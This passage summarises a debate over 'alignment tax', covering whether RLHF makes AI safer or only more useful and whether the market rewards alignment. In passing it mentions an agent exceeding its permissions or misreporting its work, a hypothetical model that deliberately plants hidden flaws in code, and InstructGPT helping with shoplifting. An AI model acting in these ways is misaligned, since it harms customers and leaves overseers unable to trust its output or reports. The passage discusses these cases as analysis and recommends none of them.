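Another commenter on the post distinguished two things that "alignment tax" can mean. The first is how much alignment work reduces AI's usefulness on average, and the second is how much harder it is to build a safe transformative AI than a dangerous one. RLHF may have made the first negative while leaving the second large and positive. The reply accepted this and explained that the post valued only techniques so useful that companies would switch to them from unsafe ways of making the same gains.

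Those who put adoption first can answer that companies will build powerful AI whatever safety researchers do. Holding back a useful method would then delay it only slightly, perhaps by the few weeks that Christiano and Habryka argued over, while a safer default protects users for as long as companies keep using it. The other side's best reply rests on the same premise. If RLHF was profitable enough for companies to develop it without help, safety researchers could have left it to them and worked on problems that no company would pay to solve. This objection would hold even if RLHF had not sped up AI at all.

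### Whether usefulness comes apart from safety

A company can adopt only part of an alignment method. One reply to the post argued that if developers told raters to reward only helpfulness and ignore harm, the model would probably become more capable. Training a model to refuse some requests would then cause a small but lasting loss of capability, masked by the method's overall gains. Anthropic's 2022 results support this, since its helpful-only policies were more helpful than those also trained to be harmless. OpenAI also sold access to InstructGPT even though the model would help a user shoplift.

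The post's defenders answered that refusals are a small part of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model. Another commenter argued that usefulness and alignment measure similar things, because an AI that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned. The commenter suggested a hypothetical example of a real alignment tax, in which GPT-4's base model sometimes writes expert code with a deliberate hidden flaw, while the version trained with RLHF reliably writes beginner-level code without one. Developers would then have to accept less skilled code to avoid the deliberate flaws.

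Whether the market encourages better alignment seems to depend largely on who is harmed when a model misbehaves. A customer whose agent exceeds its permissions or misreports its work bears the damage, so the customer will pay for a better agent. The market protects people who are not customers much less. The commenter who objected to hidden failures gave the example of spambots. RLHF can train a model to find and remove spambots from a website, but it can also train the spambots themselves if raters score how human the messages look and how much they make the reader want to buy something. The commenter thought training the spambots would be easier.

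The post aims to find methods whose safety benefits a developer cannot remove. Its main interest is in building agents whose own goals include the welfare of others, on the theory that an agent needs to understand other people both to cooperate with them and to treat them well. A critic objected that an agent with a second goal must be worse at pursuing its first. The reply was that concern for others would be part of the agent's own goals, and that many social skills may depend on it. But an agent can understand people well without caring about them. Ren and colleagues list, but do not rely on, several arguments for research on machine ethics. One is that AI systems increasingly understand people's emotions, while it remains unclear how to make these systems want to help.
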